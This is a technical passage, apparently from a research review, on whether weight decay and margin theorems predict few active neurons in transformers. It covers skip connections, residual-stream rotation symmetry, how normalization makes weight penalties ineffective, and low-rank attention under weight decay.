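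The proof follows a modified margin,

(log(1/(n · loss)) − p_a(|θ|)) / |θ|^M,

which is Lyu and Li's smoothed margin with p_a subtracted from the numerator. Once strong separability holds, gradient flow always increases the modified margin, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges. Under one more condition, the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the problem

minimize |θ|² subject to y_i f_H(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

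Cai and colleagues extend these results to gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided the network is twice differentiable and the loss gets low enough for that step size.

The extra condition implies that f_H has a continuous gradient. The homogenization of a GELU network is a ReLU network, whose gradient jumps at each kink, so the KKT result doesn't cover GELU. It would cover squared GELU. The exclusion of GELU may be an artifact of the proof, since Lyu and Li proved the KKT result for ReLU networks directly. Even where the result applies, the KKT conditions don't usefully limit the number of neuron directions, as we saw for homogeneous networks.

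### Which components the theorem covers

Cai and colleagues give each component one order for its weights and another for its input. If a block with orders (M₁, M₂) receives its input from a block with orders (M₃, M₄), the two together have orders (M₁ + M₂M₃, M₂M₄). Adding the outputs of two blocks gives the larger of their weight orders and the larger of their input orders.

| Component | Order in weights | Order in input |
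|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with bias | 1 | 1 |
| Linear layer followed by ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU or SiLU | 1 | 1 |
| Pooling or residual connection | 0 | 1 |
| SwiGLU | 2 | 2 |
| Attention without softmax (linear) | 2 | 3 |
| Attention with ReLU in place of softmax | 4 | 3 |
| Normalization, softmax attention | Not covered | Not covered |

The definition excludes normalization and softmax because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. Without its normalization layers, the image network ResNet-50 has order 50.

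SwiGLU multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs by another that has passed through SiLU. Most modern language models use it or a close relative, according to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). SwiGLU has order 2 in its input, so each SwiGLU layer doubles the order of everything before it. A stack of 24 MLP layers has order 48 with ReLU or GELU, but about 50 million with SwiGLU. Real models have normalization between these layers, which prevents this compounding, but the theorem doesn't cover models with normalization.

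### The margin problem has no skip connections

Take a residual block x + Vφ(Wx), where the columns of V are the neurons' output vectors, and let the network's output be a weighted sum of the result with weights u. If φ is ReLU, multiplying all the weights by r gives

r (u · x) + r³ (u · Vφ(Wx)).

The network has order 3. Dividing by r³ leaves only the second term as r goes to infinity. If both terms equal 1 at the start, the first equals 10 and the second equals 1,000 after the weights grow tenfold.

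The same happens in every block of a deeper network, so the homogenized network keeps only the path that passes through the neurons of every block in turn. In a transformer, a late layer can use an early layer's output because the residual stream carries it past the layers in between. In the theorem's margin problem, each block receives only the output of the block before it, so there is no residual stream in which features could be directions. Strong separability also requires this network without skip connections to classify all the training data correctly with the trained weights.

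Working transformers tend to be far from the theorem's limit, in which the skip connections carry none of the signal. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained transformers without the usual normalization layers by multiplying each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a factor of order 1/√depth, which would be around 0.2 for 24 layers. The skip connections then carry most of the signal.

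Cai and colleagues show that training can meet strong separability in a small residual network:

f(x) = w₁ · x + w₂ · x + a₁φ(w₁ · x) − a₂φ(−w₂ · x),

where φ is leaky ReLU and the data are symmetric and linearly separable. Training starts with all weights at zero, where only the two skip terms have a nonzero gradient, so they start the learning. As the weights grow, the other two terms come to dominate.

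*The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) includes skip connections in its analysis by letting different parameters grow at different rates. In the residual block above, multiplying only u by c multiplies the whole output by c, including the skip term. But the resulting margin problem minimizes only the squared size of the fastest-growing parameters, here u. For the image network ResNet-18, these are the weights and biases of the last layer. Neurons inside the blocks don't add to this squared size, so minimizing it doesn't favor using few of them.

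This theorem also assumes that the suitably rescaled weights converge. For the residual block, V and W would have to settle at finite values, whereas in Cai and colleagues' theorem they grow forever. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that training discards the fastest-growing parameters if the data don't require them. This would make the model sparser by removing whole groups of parameters that share a growth rate, such as the last layer's biases, rather than surplus neurons.

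The case for neuron sparsity in residual networks is stronger with weight decay, which keeps the weights finite so that the skip term doesn't vanish. With ReLU, the one-layer argument from the previous section still works, because the neurons in the block only need to produce the difference between the required output and the block's input x.

A gated layer such as SwiGLU may even strengthen the preference for few neurons. Suppose we replace its SiLU with ReLU. Each neuron then has two input vectors and one output vector, and its contribution scales with the product P of their three lengths. For a given P, the smallest weight decay penalty, measured as the sum of the squared lengths, is 3P^(2/3). If k identical copies share the contribution equally, the penalty is 3P^(2/3) · k^(1/3), so eight copies have twice the penalty of one neuron, whereas eight copies of an ordinary ReLU neuron have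 the same penalty as one. Weight decay would therefore favour merging duplicates in a gated layer, at least before we account for normalization. With SiLU, this calculation is only approximate.

### How slowly the limit arrives

Cai and colleagues proved that the parameter norm grows like (log t)^(1/M), where the training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The true normalized margin can exceed the modified margin by a fraction of order (log t)^(−1/M). The table gives both quantities for log t = 30, without constant factors.

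| Order M | Growth of the norm | Error factor | log t for an error factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.48 | 0.18 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 10⁵⁰ |

When log t is 30, the training time t is about 10¹³, or 100 trillion steps at a step size of 0.1. At the theorem's rate, the training loss would then be around 10⁻¹⁶. Yet in a network of order 50, the norm has grown by a factor of only about 1.07, and the stated error has hardly started to shrink. In an exactly homogeneous network, p_a is zero and the error shrinks like 1/log t at any depth, which gives 0.03 here, but the norm still grows just as slowly.

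We can also estimate when the skip connections would become negligible. Take a chain of 24 residual blocks with one neuron each and positive inputs and weights. If each neuron contributes g times its input, the chain multiplies the input by (1 + g)²⁴. With g = 1, this factor is about 16.8 million, and the route through all 24 neurons contributes only 1 of it. For that route to supply half the output, g must be about 34, so the weights must be 5.8 times as large as they are when g = 1. With an output weight, the network has order 49, so log t would have to increase by a factor of more than 10³⁷ for the weights to grow that much.

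The skip connections therefore remain important throughout any possible training run of such a network. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their theorem, since the final phase of training is slow or appears only at impractically low losses.

### Rotating the residual stream

Even if training did minimize the sum of squared weights, this would not favour any particular coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose we apply the same rotation to every stream vector and to every neuron's input and output vectors, and rotate the embeddings and output matrix to match. Every neuron still receives the same weighted sum, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. The sum of squared weights and the transformer's output on every text also stay the same.

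In the example from the first section, the stream was (3, 1) and neuron 1 had input weights (2, −1) and output vector (0, 0.4). The table shows the effect of a rotation of about 53 degrees.

| Quantity | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Input weights | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Neuron's value | 5 | 5 |
| Output vector | (0, 0.4) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| New stream | (3, 3) | (−0.6, 4.2) |
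| Sum of squared weights | 5.16 | 5.16 |

The original neuron writes to one coordinate and the rotated neuron writes to both, but weight decay penalizes them equally. Normalization preserves this symmetry if it divides the stream by its root mean square and multiplies all coordinates by a single number. If each coordinate has its own learned multiplier, we can absorb the multipliers into the next matrix before rotating. This leaves the function unchanged but may change the weight penalty.

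As in other deep networks, ReLU breaks this symmetry for neuron values. On the input (3, 1), the weighted sums of the two neurons in the first section are 5 and −2, which ReLU turns into 5 and 0. If we first rotate (5, −2) by the same angle, we get (4.6, 2.8). ReLU leaves these positive numbers unchanged, so rotating back gives (5, −2) instead of (5, 0). ReLU therefore distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, which is why neuron directions are meaningful in the two-layer theory.

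The rotation symmetry doesn't rule out features that are directions in the residual stream. Weight decay may still affect the angles between these directions, since rotation doesn't change the angles. But it can't determine the orientation of the whole set, so it gives no reason to expect a feature to lie along a coordinate.

### What creates preferred coordinates in practice

Trained transformers do have unusual coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took extremely large values. Rotating the trained model's stream and weights together barely changed its loss, so its function was symmetric under rotation, and something during training had made these coordinates unusual.

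The main suspected cause was Adam, the optimizer that developers use for most language models. It scales each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that two rotated copies of a transformer produce the same outputs at every step with stochastic gradient descent, but not with Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed a similar effect inside attention. Two copies of a model that differed only by a rotation of the query and key weights in each head diverged at Adam's first step. By the end of training, the products of these weights differed by 56%.

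Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. With one shared rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used, but not in those of the stream. With a different rotation at each point, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models trained as well as the original, so the preferred coordinates seem to be a side effect that isn't necessary for training the model well. The researchers ruled out the details of normalization as the cause and largely ruled out numerical precision, but they didn't prove that Adam was responsible.

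Later experiments point to several causes acting together. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured excess kurtosis, which is near zero for a bell curve and high if a few values are extreme, in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 when Muon, an optimizer whose updates rotate with the gradients, replaced Adam for everything except the embeddings. Using Muon for the embeddings too lowered it only to 361. It fell to 0.04 when Muon was combined with a single multiplier in each normalization layer and an extra matrix next to the embeddings. Experiments by He and colleagues also found outliers in models whose normalization layers had no learned multipliers. Removing normalization reduced kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude, even with Adam.

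These coordinates are also poor candidates for features. Qiu and colleagues found coordinates in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS that were large for nearly every token, whatever the text. They explain these outliers as a way to control normalization, since the size of an outlier affects how much the other coordinates shrink. Suppose 99 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100. Dividing by the root mean square shrinks the 99 to about 0.10, but if the outlier is only 50, they shrink to about 0.20. In one of their models, the learned multiplier for such a coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1, so the next layer received little of the outlier. When they added a separate way to rescale activations to a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest value fell from 2,800 to 430 and the training loss improved slightly.

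## Check normalization layers

The theory of few active neurons depends on a link between the size of the weights and the function the network computes. In the margin theorems, larger weights give larger outputs, and under weight decay a more complex function needs larger weights. Normalization breaks both links. If a layer computes Wx before a normalization step and we triple W, the normalization divides by a number three times as large, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before. Theorists call such weights scale-invariant.

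The normalized margin is meaningless for scale-invariant weights. Shrinking W doesn't change the margin but lowers the weight norm that divides it, so the ratio can be made arbitrarily large. Weight decay has the same problem, because W can be made arbitrarily small without changing the function the network computes. Cai and colleagues' near-homogeneity condition excludes normalization. They believe a broader definition could include it, but leave this to future work.

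The normalization's position determines which weights are scale-invariant. Batch normalization, common in image networks, standardizes each neuron's weighted sum over a batch of examples, so each neuron's input weights are scale-invariant on their own. Layer normalization rescales a whole layer's outputs together. As Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) point out in *Rotational Equilibrium*, this makes the layer's weights scale-invariant as a whole, but not those of a single neuron.

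Most transformers normalize the residual stream before each layer and add the layer's output to the unnormalized stream. Doubling one MLP layer's output matrix therefore doubles that layer's contribution relative to the rest of the stream. Rescaling a single MLP matrix changes the function, but a joint rescaling of many matrices does not.

### Shrinking a transformer at no cost

What follows is a derivation from the architecture, not a theorem from the literature. Take a transformer with ReLU in its MLP layers and root-mean-square normalization before every attention layer, every MLP layer and the final output matrix. Ignore biases and the small stabilizing constant that prevents division by zero. Choose any positive number s and change the weights as follows:

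- Multiply the embeddings, which are the starting vectors of the stream, by s².
- Multiply the input and output matrices of every MLP layer by s.
- Multiply the value and output matrices of every attention layer by s. The value matrix produces the vectors that attention averages, and the output matrix maps the average back to the stream.
- Leave the final output matrix unchanged, along with the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights.

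The stream now starts at s² times its old value. Normalization removes this factor, so the first layer receives the same input as before. In an MLP layer, the input and output matrices each contribute a factor of s, and ReLU preserves the first, so the layer adds s² times its old output to the stream. The same holds for attention, because the attention weights haven't changed. The stream therefore stays at s² times its old value until the last normalization removes the factor, and the transformer's output is unchanged on every text.

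The table shows this for the stream (3, 1) and neuron 1 from the first section, now with normalization before the neuron.

| Quantity | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 1) | (0.03, 0.01) |
| After normalization | (1.34, 0.45) | (1.34, 0.45) |
| Input weights | (2, −1) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| Neuron's value | 2.24 | 0.224 |
| Output vector | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.04) |
| New stream | (3, 1.89) | (0.03, 0.0189) |
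| After the next normalization | (1.20, 0.75) | (1.20, 0.75) |
| Sum of squared weights | 15.16 | 0.053 |

For the whole transformer, the sum of squared weights is

s² · (MLP, value and output matrices) + s⁴ · (embeddings) + K,

where each bracket stands for the squared weights of those parts at s = 1, and K for those of the query, key and final output matrices. As s approaches zero, only K remains. A thousand neurons like the one in the table cost 5,160 at s = 1 and about 0.5 at s = 0.01. The infimum, which is the value the cost approaches without reaching it, is therefore the same however many MLP neurons the transformer uses. If extra neurons allowed a smaller K, the penalty would even favour adding them.

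With weight decay, the training objective also has no minimum for gradient descent to converge to, because reducing s always lowers the penalty without changing the training loss.

Biases fit the same scheme if we multiply those inside a layer by s and those added to the stream by s². The stabilizing constant limits how far we can shrink the stream. If the constant is 10⁻⁵, normalization stops cancelling the scale once the stream's entries approach 0.003. In models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the final output, shrinking the embeddings also shrinks the outputs, unless a learned multiplier makes up for it. With GELU, shrinking the input matrix would change the shape of the activation. We can multiply the output matrix by s² instead, but then the penalty on each neuron's input weights stays the same. In a SwiGLU layer, this applies to the input matrix inside SiLU.

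The most important limit is that the derivation compares final values of the training objective, not training paths. Weight decay shrinks all matrices by the same percentage, unlike the rescaling above. If every weight shrinks by 1%, the embeddings shrink by 1% but the MLP layers' contributions shrink by about 2%, so the function changes and gradients from the training examples have to restore the balance. Merging two ReLU neurons that do the same job in different directions also still lowers the weight penalty at any given size of the stream. The calculation removes the theorem's reason to expect few neurons at the optimum, but weight decay could still reduce their number during training.

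### An equilibrium instead of an optimum

Only the direction of scale-invariant weights affects the function, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, and doubling the weights halves the gradient. Without weight decay, each step of plain gradient descent therefore makes the vector longer, and a longer vector turns more slowly. Training speed is better measured by the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate η divided by the squared weight norm for plain gradient descent, or by the norm itself for Adam, which divides out the size of the gradient. Weight decay limits the growth of the norm, so the direction can keep changing.

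Growth from the updates and shrinkage from weight decay eventually balance. Kosson and colleagues worked out this equilibrium for several optimizers, on the assumption that random noise dominates the updates. For AdamW, the usual combination of Adam and weight decay, the equilibrium norm of a vector with C weights is about

√(ηC / 2λ),

where λ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the norm settles at 2.24 and the vector turns by about 0.19 degrees per step if Adam's momentum parameter is 0.9. Doubling λ lowers the norm to 1.58 and raises the rotation to 0.26 degrees.

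This formula doesn't include the training data or the neuron's usefulness. In the two-layer theory, a neuron that doesn't help fit the data shrinks to zero. A useless neuron with scale-invariant input weights would instead have the same norm as a useful one while its direction changed randomly, as long as it receives some gradient noise. Its input weights alone wouldn't show that the network would work without it.

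Real training follows the prediction fairly well. Kosson and colleagues found the expected rotation in the scale-invariant layers of an image network and of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 modified to be scale-invariant. In an ordinary GPT-2, the rotation was often close to the prediction. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) compares two language-model runs, one with twice the learning rate and half the weight decay of the other. The formula predicts that this doubles the norm. The norms of the query and key matrices did roughly double, so their squares differed about fourfold, yet the loss curves nearly overlapped. The formula is less reliable before equilibrium. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) uses a similar model and reports that it doesn't accurately predict how norms evolve in practice, though its equilibrium values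 remain informative.

### Removing weight decay but keeping its benefits

If weight decay acts through the effective learning rate, we should be able to get its benefits without penalizing weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* on image classifiers with batch normalization. Weight decay raised one network's accuracy on new images from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained the network without weight decay, but after each epoch rescaled every normalized layer to the norm it had in the run with weight decay. This closed almost the whole accuracy gap, although rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions at that moment, only the effective learning rate afterwards. Applying weight decay only to the last layer, the only layer where it could constrain the function, made little difference.

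In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the idea with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. With an adjusted learning rate, a run without weight decay reproduced the entire loss curve of a run with it. This worked only at full numerical precision; in bfloat16, the lower-precision format standard for large models, the runs without weight decay diverged. They conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", which is the role it has in the theory of few active neurons.

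The most thorough test is in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained pairs of transformers with different learning rates and weight norms, but kept the ratio of learning rate to weight norm the same within each pair at every step. In 26 comparisons, on models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the median difference between the loss curves was 0.0025, and all differences were below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of these set-ups produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

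Scale invariance can't fully explain this agreement. When Liu and colleagues removed normalization from the queries and keys, the average difference grew from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When they also fixed the learned multipliers in the remaining normalization layers, which makes the network more scale-invariant, the difference grew to 0.0184. They don't determine what causes the agreement.

Some developers drop weight decay altogether. Kosson and colleagues held each neuron's weight norm constant and set its rotation directly. GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 this way, the same as with weight decay and slightly better than the 3.21 it reached with neither method. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) describes fixing the norm after each update as a promising alternative for language models, although it overtook weight decay with one learning rate schedule and stayed behind throughout with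 another. In models trained this way, the sum of squared weights in the fixed-norm matrices is the same for every solution, so it can't favour solutions with fewer neurons.

All these comparisons measure only losses and accuracies. They show that the penalty isn't needed for good predictions, but they don't show whether it changes how many neurons a network uses, because two networks can have the same loss and use very different numbers of neurons.

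### What stops the weights from shrinking to zero

The free rescaling suggests that strong weight decay should drive the weights toward zero. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) studied what happens then in *Weight-norm Criticality*. When scale-invariant weights shrink by half, the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, becomes four times as large in their directions. Gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. This gives a critical weight norm of

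√(ηρ / 2),

where ρ is the curvature times the squared weight norm and doesn't depend on the scale. Below the critical norm, updates overshoot and the loss can jump.

In small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, stronger weight decay made spikes more pronounced only when the networks used normalization. Li and colleagues saw the same trend in a transformer with 187 million parameters at decay strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1. Even 0.5 is well above the 0.1 and 0.3 that D'Angelo and colleagues used. When Li and colleagues exempted the MLP layers from weight decay, the transformer had fewer spikes and a lower training loss. But this exemption removes the penalty from the weights that the two-layer theory is about.

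### A margin problem without the hidden layers

Training without weight decay leads to a similar conclusion. The theorem of Kunin and colleagues, which the previous section applied to a residual block, also covers normalization. It concerns quasi-homogeneous networks, in which each parameter θᵢ has its own rate λᵢ (λ here is not the strength of weight decay). Multiplying every θᵢ by e^(αλᵢ) must multiply the output by e^α. In a homogeneous network, all rates can be equal.

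Consider a classifier w · h(x) + b, where h(x) is the normalized output of the last hidden layer. Multiplying w and b by a constant multiplies the output by it, so they have rate 1. The earlier weights don't need to grow at all, so they have rate 0. Since the margin problem penalizes only the parameters with the highest rate, it is to

minimize |w|² + b² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

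The earlier layers matter only through the vectors h(x) they can produce, so a layer with 10,000 neuron directions requires no more work than a layer with ten.

A linear example shows the effect of such a lopsided objective. The classifier must separate training data that fill two balls of radius r, centered at opposite points μ and −μ, each at distance 1 from the origin. In the ordinary version, each coordinate's coefficient is a single parameter. In the quasi-homogeneous version, only the first coordinate's coefficient is a single parameter, and the others are products of several parameters. To reach a coefficient of about a million, a single parameter has to grow to a million, but ten multiplied parameters need only grow to 4 each. As the weights grow without limit, the parameters in the products become negligibly small compared with the single parameter, so the margin problem penalizes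 only the first coefficient.

Kunin and colleagues measured robustness as the distance between the class boundary and the nearest ball. It is 1 − r in the ordinary version and

√(1 − ρ²/r²) · (√(1 − ρ²) − √(r² − ρ²))

in the other, where ρ is now the length of the part of μ that lies outside the first coordinate. The table gives both for ρ = 0.5.

| Radius r | Ordinary version | Quasi-homogeneous version |
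|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Smaller balls are easier to separate, but the second classifier ends up closer to them because it relies as little as possible on the first coordinate, which separates the classes best. In the experiment, the first coefficient dropped to zero once the radius fell below 0.5 and the other coordinates were sufficient. The resulting model is sparser, but the coordinate disappeared because of how the network parameterizes it, so this kind of sparsity doesn't show which properties of the input matter.

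For deep classifiers, Kunin and colleagues assume that the earlier layers can produce any normalized vectors and that the last hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. Every global optimum of the same objective then shows neural collapse, with one vector per class, although training may end at another KKT point. We can rotate the class vectors and the last layer's weights together without changing the objective or the margins, provided the average of each vector's entries stays at zero, as layer normalization requires. The optimum therefore doesn't assign classes to individual units.

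### Where a preference for few neurons could remain

In one kind of normalized network, the preference for few neurons survives. Ergen, Sahiner and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks*, studied networks in which each neuron computes

a · ReLU(γz + α),

where z is the neuron's standardized weighted sum and γ and α are a learned multiplier and shift. The input weights are scale-invariant and cost nothing in the limit. But multiplying γ and α by c and dividing a by c leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, just as with the input and output weights of an ordinary ReLU neuron. By the same algebra, the smallest penalty is |a|√(γ² + α²), so weight decay again becomes an L1 penalty on neurons.

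Ergen and colleagues give an explicit optimal solution for a two-layer network with at least as many inputs as training examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. A network with one output needs only two neurons, one for the positive labels and one for the negative. A classifier needs one neuron per class, which fires only on the training examples of that class. In this special case, the optimum given by the theory has few neurons, and they are monosemantic with respect to the classes. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) derives a similar penalty for the smallest-norm network that fits the data exactly. In a wide enough network, all optimal solutions follow from it, except that neurons may still be split into copies.

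The result holds only if weight decay applies to γ and α. If they are exempt, multiplying both by 1,000 and dividing a by 1,000 cuts the remaining penalty by a factor of a million, and the preference disappears. Kosson and colleagues call it common and good practice to apply weight decay only to weight vectors. A transformer's normalization layers also have one multiplier for each coordinate of the residual stream, not for each MLP neuron, so the L1 penalty doesn't carry over directly even when weight decay applies to the multipliers.

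Researchers could test whether weight decay still reduces the number of neurons in a transformer by training ReLU transformers with and without normalization. This is feasible because He and colleagues have already trained transformers without the usual normalization layers. The researchers would train each version at several strengths of weight decay and, for each strength, add a control run with the same effective learning rate but no weight decay. After training to the same loss with several random seeds, they would count the distinct neuron directions in each MLP layer.

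If weight decay acts only through the effective learning rate, each normalized model and its control should have about the same number of directions. If the penalty itself still favours few neurons, the model with weight decay should have fewer. The versions without normalization would show whether the method can detect the effect, because their penalty still depends on the function. Exempting the embeddings from weight decay and fixing their norm would be a further check, because it blocks the free rescaling. Any preference for few neurons that the rescaling had hidden should then become stronger.

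## Check attention layers

Attention layers contain no neurons in the sense of the two-layer theorem, because they apply no activation function to individual units. Theorists have instead found that weight decay pushes products of attention matrices toward low rank and that, in simplified models, training leads an attention head to concentrate on one token.

### Softmax and homogeneity

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. Suppose a head updates a token with vector z, and the tokens in view have vectors x₁ to x_T. The key matrix W_K maps each x_t to a shorter vector, the query matrix W_Q does the same to z, and the dot product of the two results is the attention score:

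s_t = (W_K x_t) · (W_Q z).

Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights:

a_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_T)).

The head then multiplies the weighted average of the token vectors by the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. Its output therefore depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_KᵀW_Q, and on the value and output matrices only through W_O W_V.

Softmax attention falls outside the near-homogeneous results because the attention weights almost stop changing as the query and key matrices grow. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling both matrices raises the first score to 9, and the attention weights become 0.9999 and 0.0001. If we multiply the query, key, value and output matrices by r, the head's output grows like r², while the attention moves entirely to the token with the highest score. After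 division by r², the limit is a head that copies from one token. Its output jumps when a tiny change in the matrices gives another token the highest score. But Cai and colleagues prove that the limit of a near-homogeneous network is continuous, so the head can't be near-homogeneous of order 2. With any higher order the limit would be zero, and a network that always outputs zero can't classify the training data as strong separability requires.

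Linear and ReLU attention avoid the problem because multiplying all their weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. For example, tripling all four matrices in ReLU attention multiplies its output by 81. Standard transformers use softmax, so the margin theorem wouldn't apply to them even without normalization.

### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

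The key-query product W has no activation function between its two matrices, so the earlier formula for deep linear networks applies with two layers. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of W, the smallest penalty is

min ½(|W_K|² + |W_Q|²) = σ₁ + σ₂ + …,

which is the nuclear norm of W. Weight decay thus becomes an L1 penalty here too, but on singular values instead of neurons.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works out a simple case in which a product of two matrices must reproduce a target matrix under squared error. A penalty of strength λ on the two matrices subtracts λ from each of the target's singular values and sets those below λ to zero. The same penalty on a single matrix divides every singular value by 1 + λ, so none becomes zero. The table shows both cases for λ = 0.5.

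| Target | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single matrix | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The main theorem applies to any differentiable loss that depends on the two matrices only through their product. It shows that every local minimum with the squared penalty is also a local minimum with the nuclear norm, within the rank that the head's size allows, so training doesn't have to reach a global optimum. Under gradient flow, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially if the weights stay bounded, so the preference for low rank can take effect long before training converges.

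The theory is weaker for AdamW. Under simplifying assumptions, AdamW has the same stationary points as training with a penalty whose strength is the weight decay times Adam's small stabilizing constant. That constant was 10⁻⁸ in the paper's language models, so a weight decay of 0.1 would correspond to a penalty on the order of 10⁻⁹. Evidence for a noticeable effect in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

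### Measured ranks

Kobayashi and colleagues trained three kinds of transformer with AdamW: a two-layer model that recalled pairs of symbols, a language model with 125 million parameters, and an image classifier. They varied weight decay in the attention layers and measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In all three models, the rank of both products fell as weight decay increased. Even a decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3 and LLaMA, gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay.

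They also examined the released LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In its attention heads, half the sum of squared weights almost equalled the nuclear norm, as the theory predicts. Weight decay therefore amounted to a nuclear-norm penalty, but this comparison doesn't show how much the penalty lowered the rank.

The next table gives the language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The standard errors are 0.01 to 0.03.

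| Decay in MLP layers | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

A weight decay of 0.1 on the attention layers gave the best result in each row of the table, while the MLP layers benefited from stronger decay. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that some pressure toward low rank helps but too much hurts. However, weight decay also changes the effective learning rate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

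In larger models, the usual weight decay seems to lower rank much less. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. More decay again lowered the rank, but at the usual 0.1 the key-query and value-output products stayed close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key-query product and left the value-output product nearly full rank. In the OLMo-2 models, lower rank correlated with better performance up to a decay of 0.6, but this doesn't show that lower rank caused the improvement.

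The results may disagree partly because the runs accumulated different amounts of weight decay. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. Based on the published settings, a decay of 0.1 would by itself have shrunk the initial weights by more than 99% in the language models of Kobayashi and colleagues, but by only about a quarter in the shorter OLMo-2 runs of Han and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because the released OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters trained for far longer and is also nearly full-rank.

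Some transformers also normalize queries and keys, so the loss no longer depends only on the product of the query and key matrices. Li (2026) points out in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that weight decay then shrinks all singular values by the same percentage, which leaves the rank unchanged. In a small transformer that learned addition modulo 97, the effective rank of these matrices stayed near 25 with ordinary weight decay and fell to about 3 with a penalty similar to the nuclear norm. This is preliminary evidence from one task.

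*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) also reports low effective ranks in several smaller language models, although its theory's assumptions might not hold for them. Ordinary weight decay does not reduce rank as far as possible, however. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) replaced it with a direct nuclear-norm penalty in LLaMA models of 124 to 500 million parameters, which made them easier to compress at the same validation loss.

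### Choosing one token

The second line of theory concerns the attention weights. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) started it by studying a single head with a fixed linear readout. A token's usefulness is the readout's output for that token alone, multiplied by the correct label. The head outputs an attention-weighted average of the tokens, so the loss is lowest when all the attention is on the most useful one. Softmax never reaches a weight of exactly 1, so training keeps enlarging the attention scores, just as training with logistic loss keeps enlarging a classifier's weights.

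The direction in which the key-query matrix W grows can again solve a margin problem:

minimize |W| subject to (x_best − x_t)ᵀ W z ≥ 1 for every other token t in every training text.

The margin here separates the best token from the others in the same text, not one class from another. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, give the most precise result. They train W as a single matrix, use gradient descent with steps of fixed length, and start from small weights pointing in any direction. They assume that the margin problem has a solution, that all tokens except the best are equally useful within a text, and that tokens from different texts are nearly perpendicular, except that the best tokens of texts with the same label resemble one another. After enough steps t, the cosine of the angle between W and the max-margin solution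 is then at least

1 − C / t^(3/4),

where C doesn't depend on t. Sixteen times as many steps shrink the allowed gap by a factor of eight. The attention on the best token approaches 1 exponentially fast.

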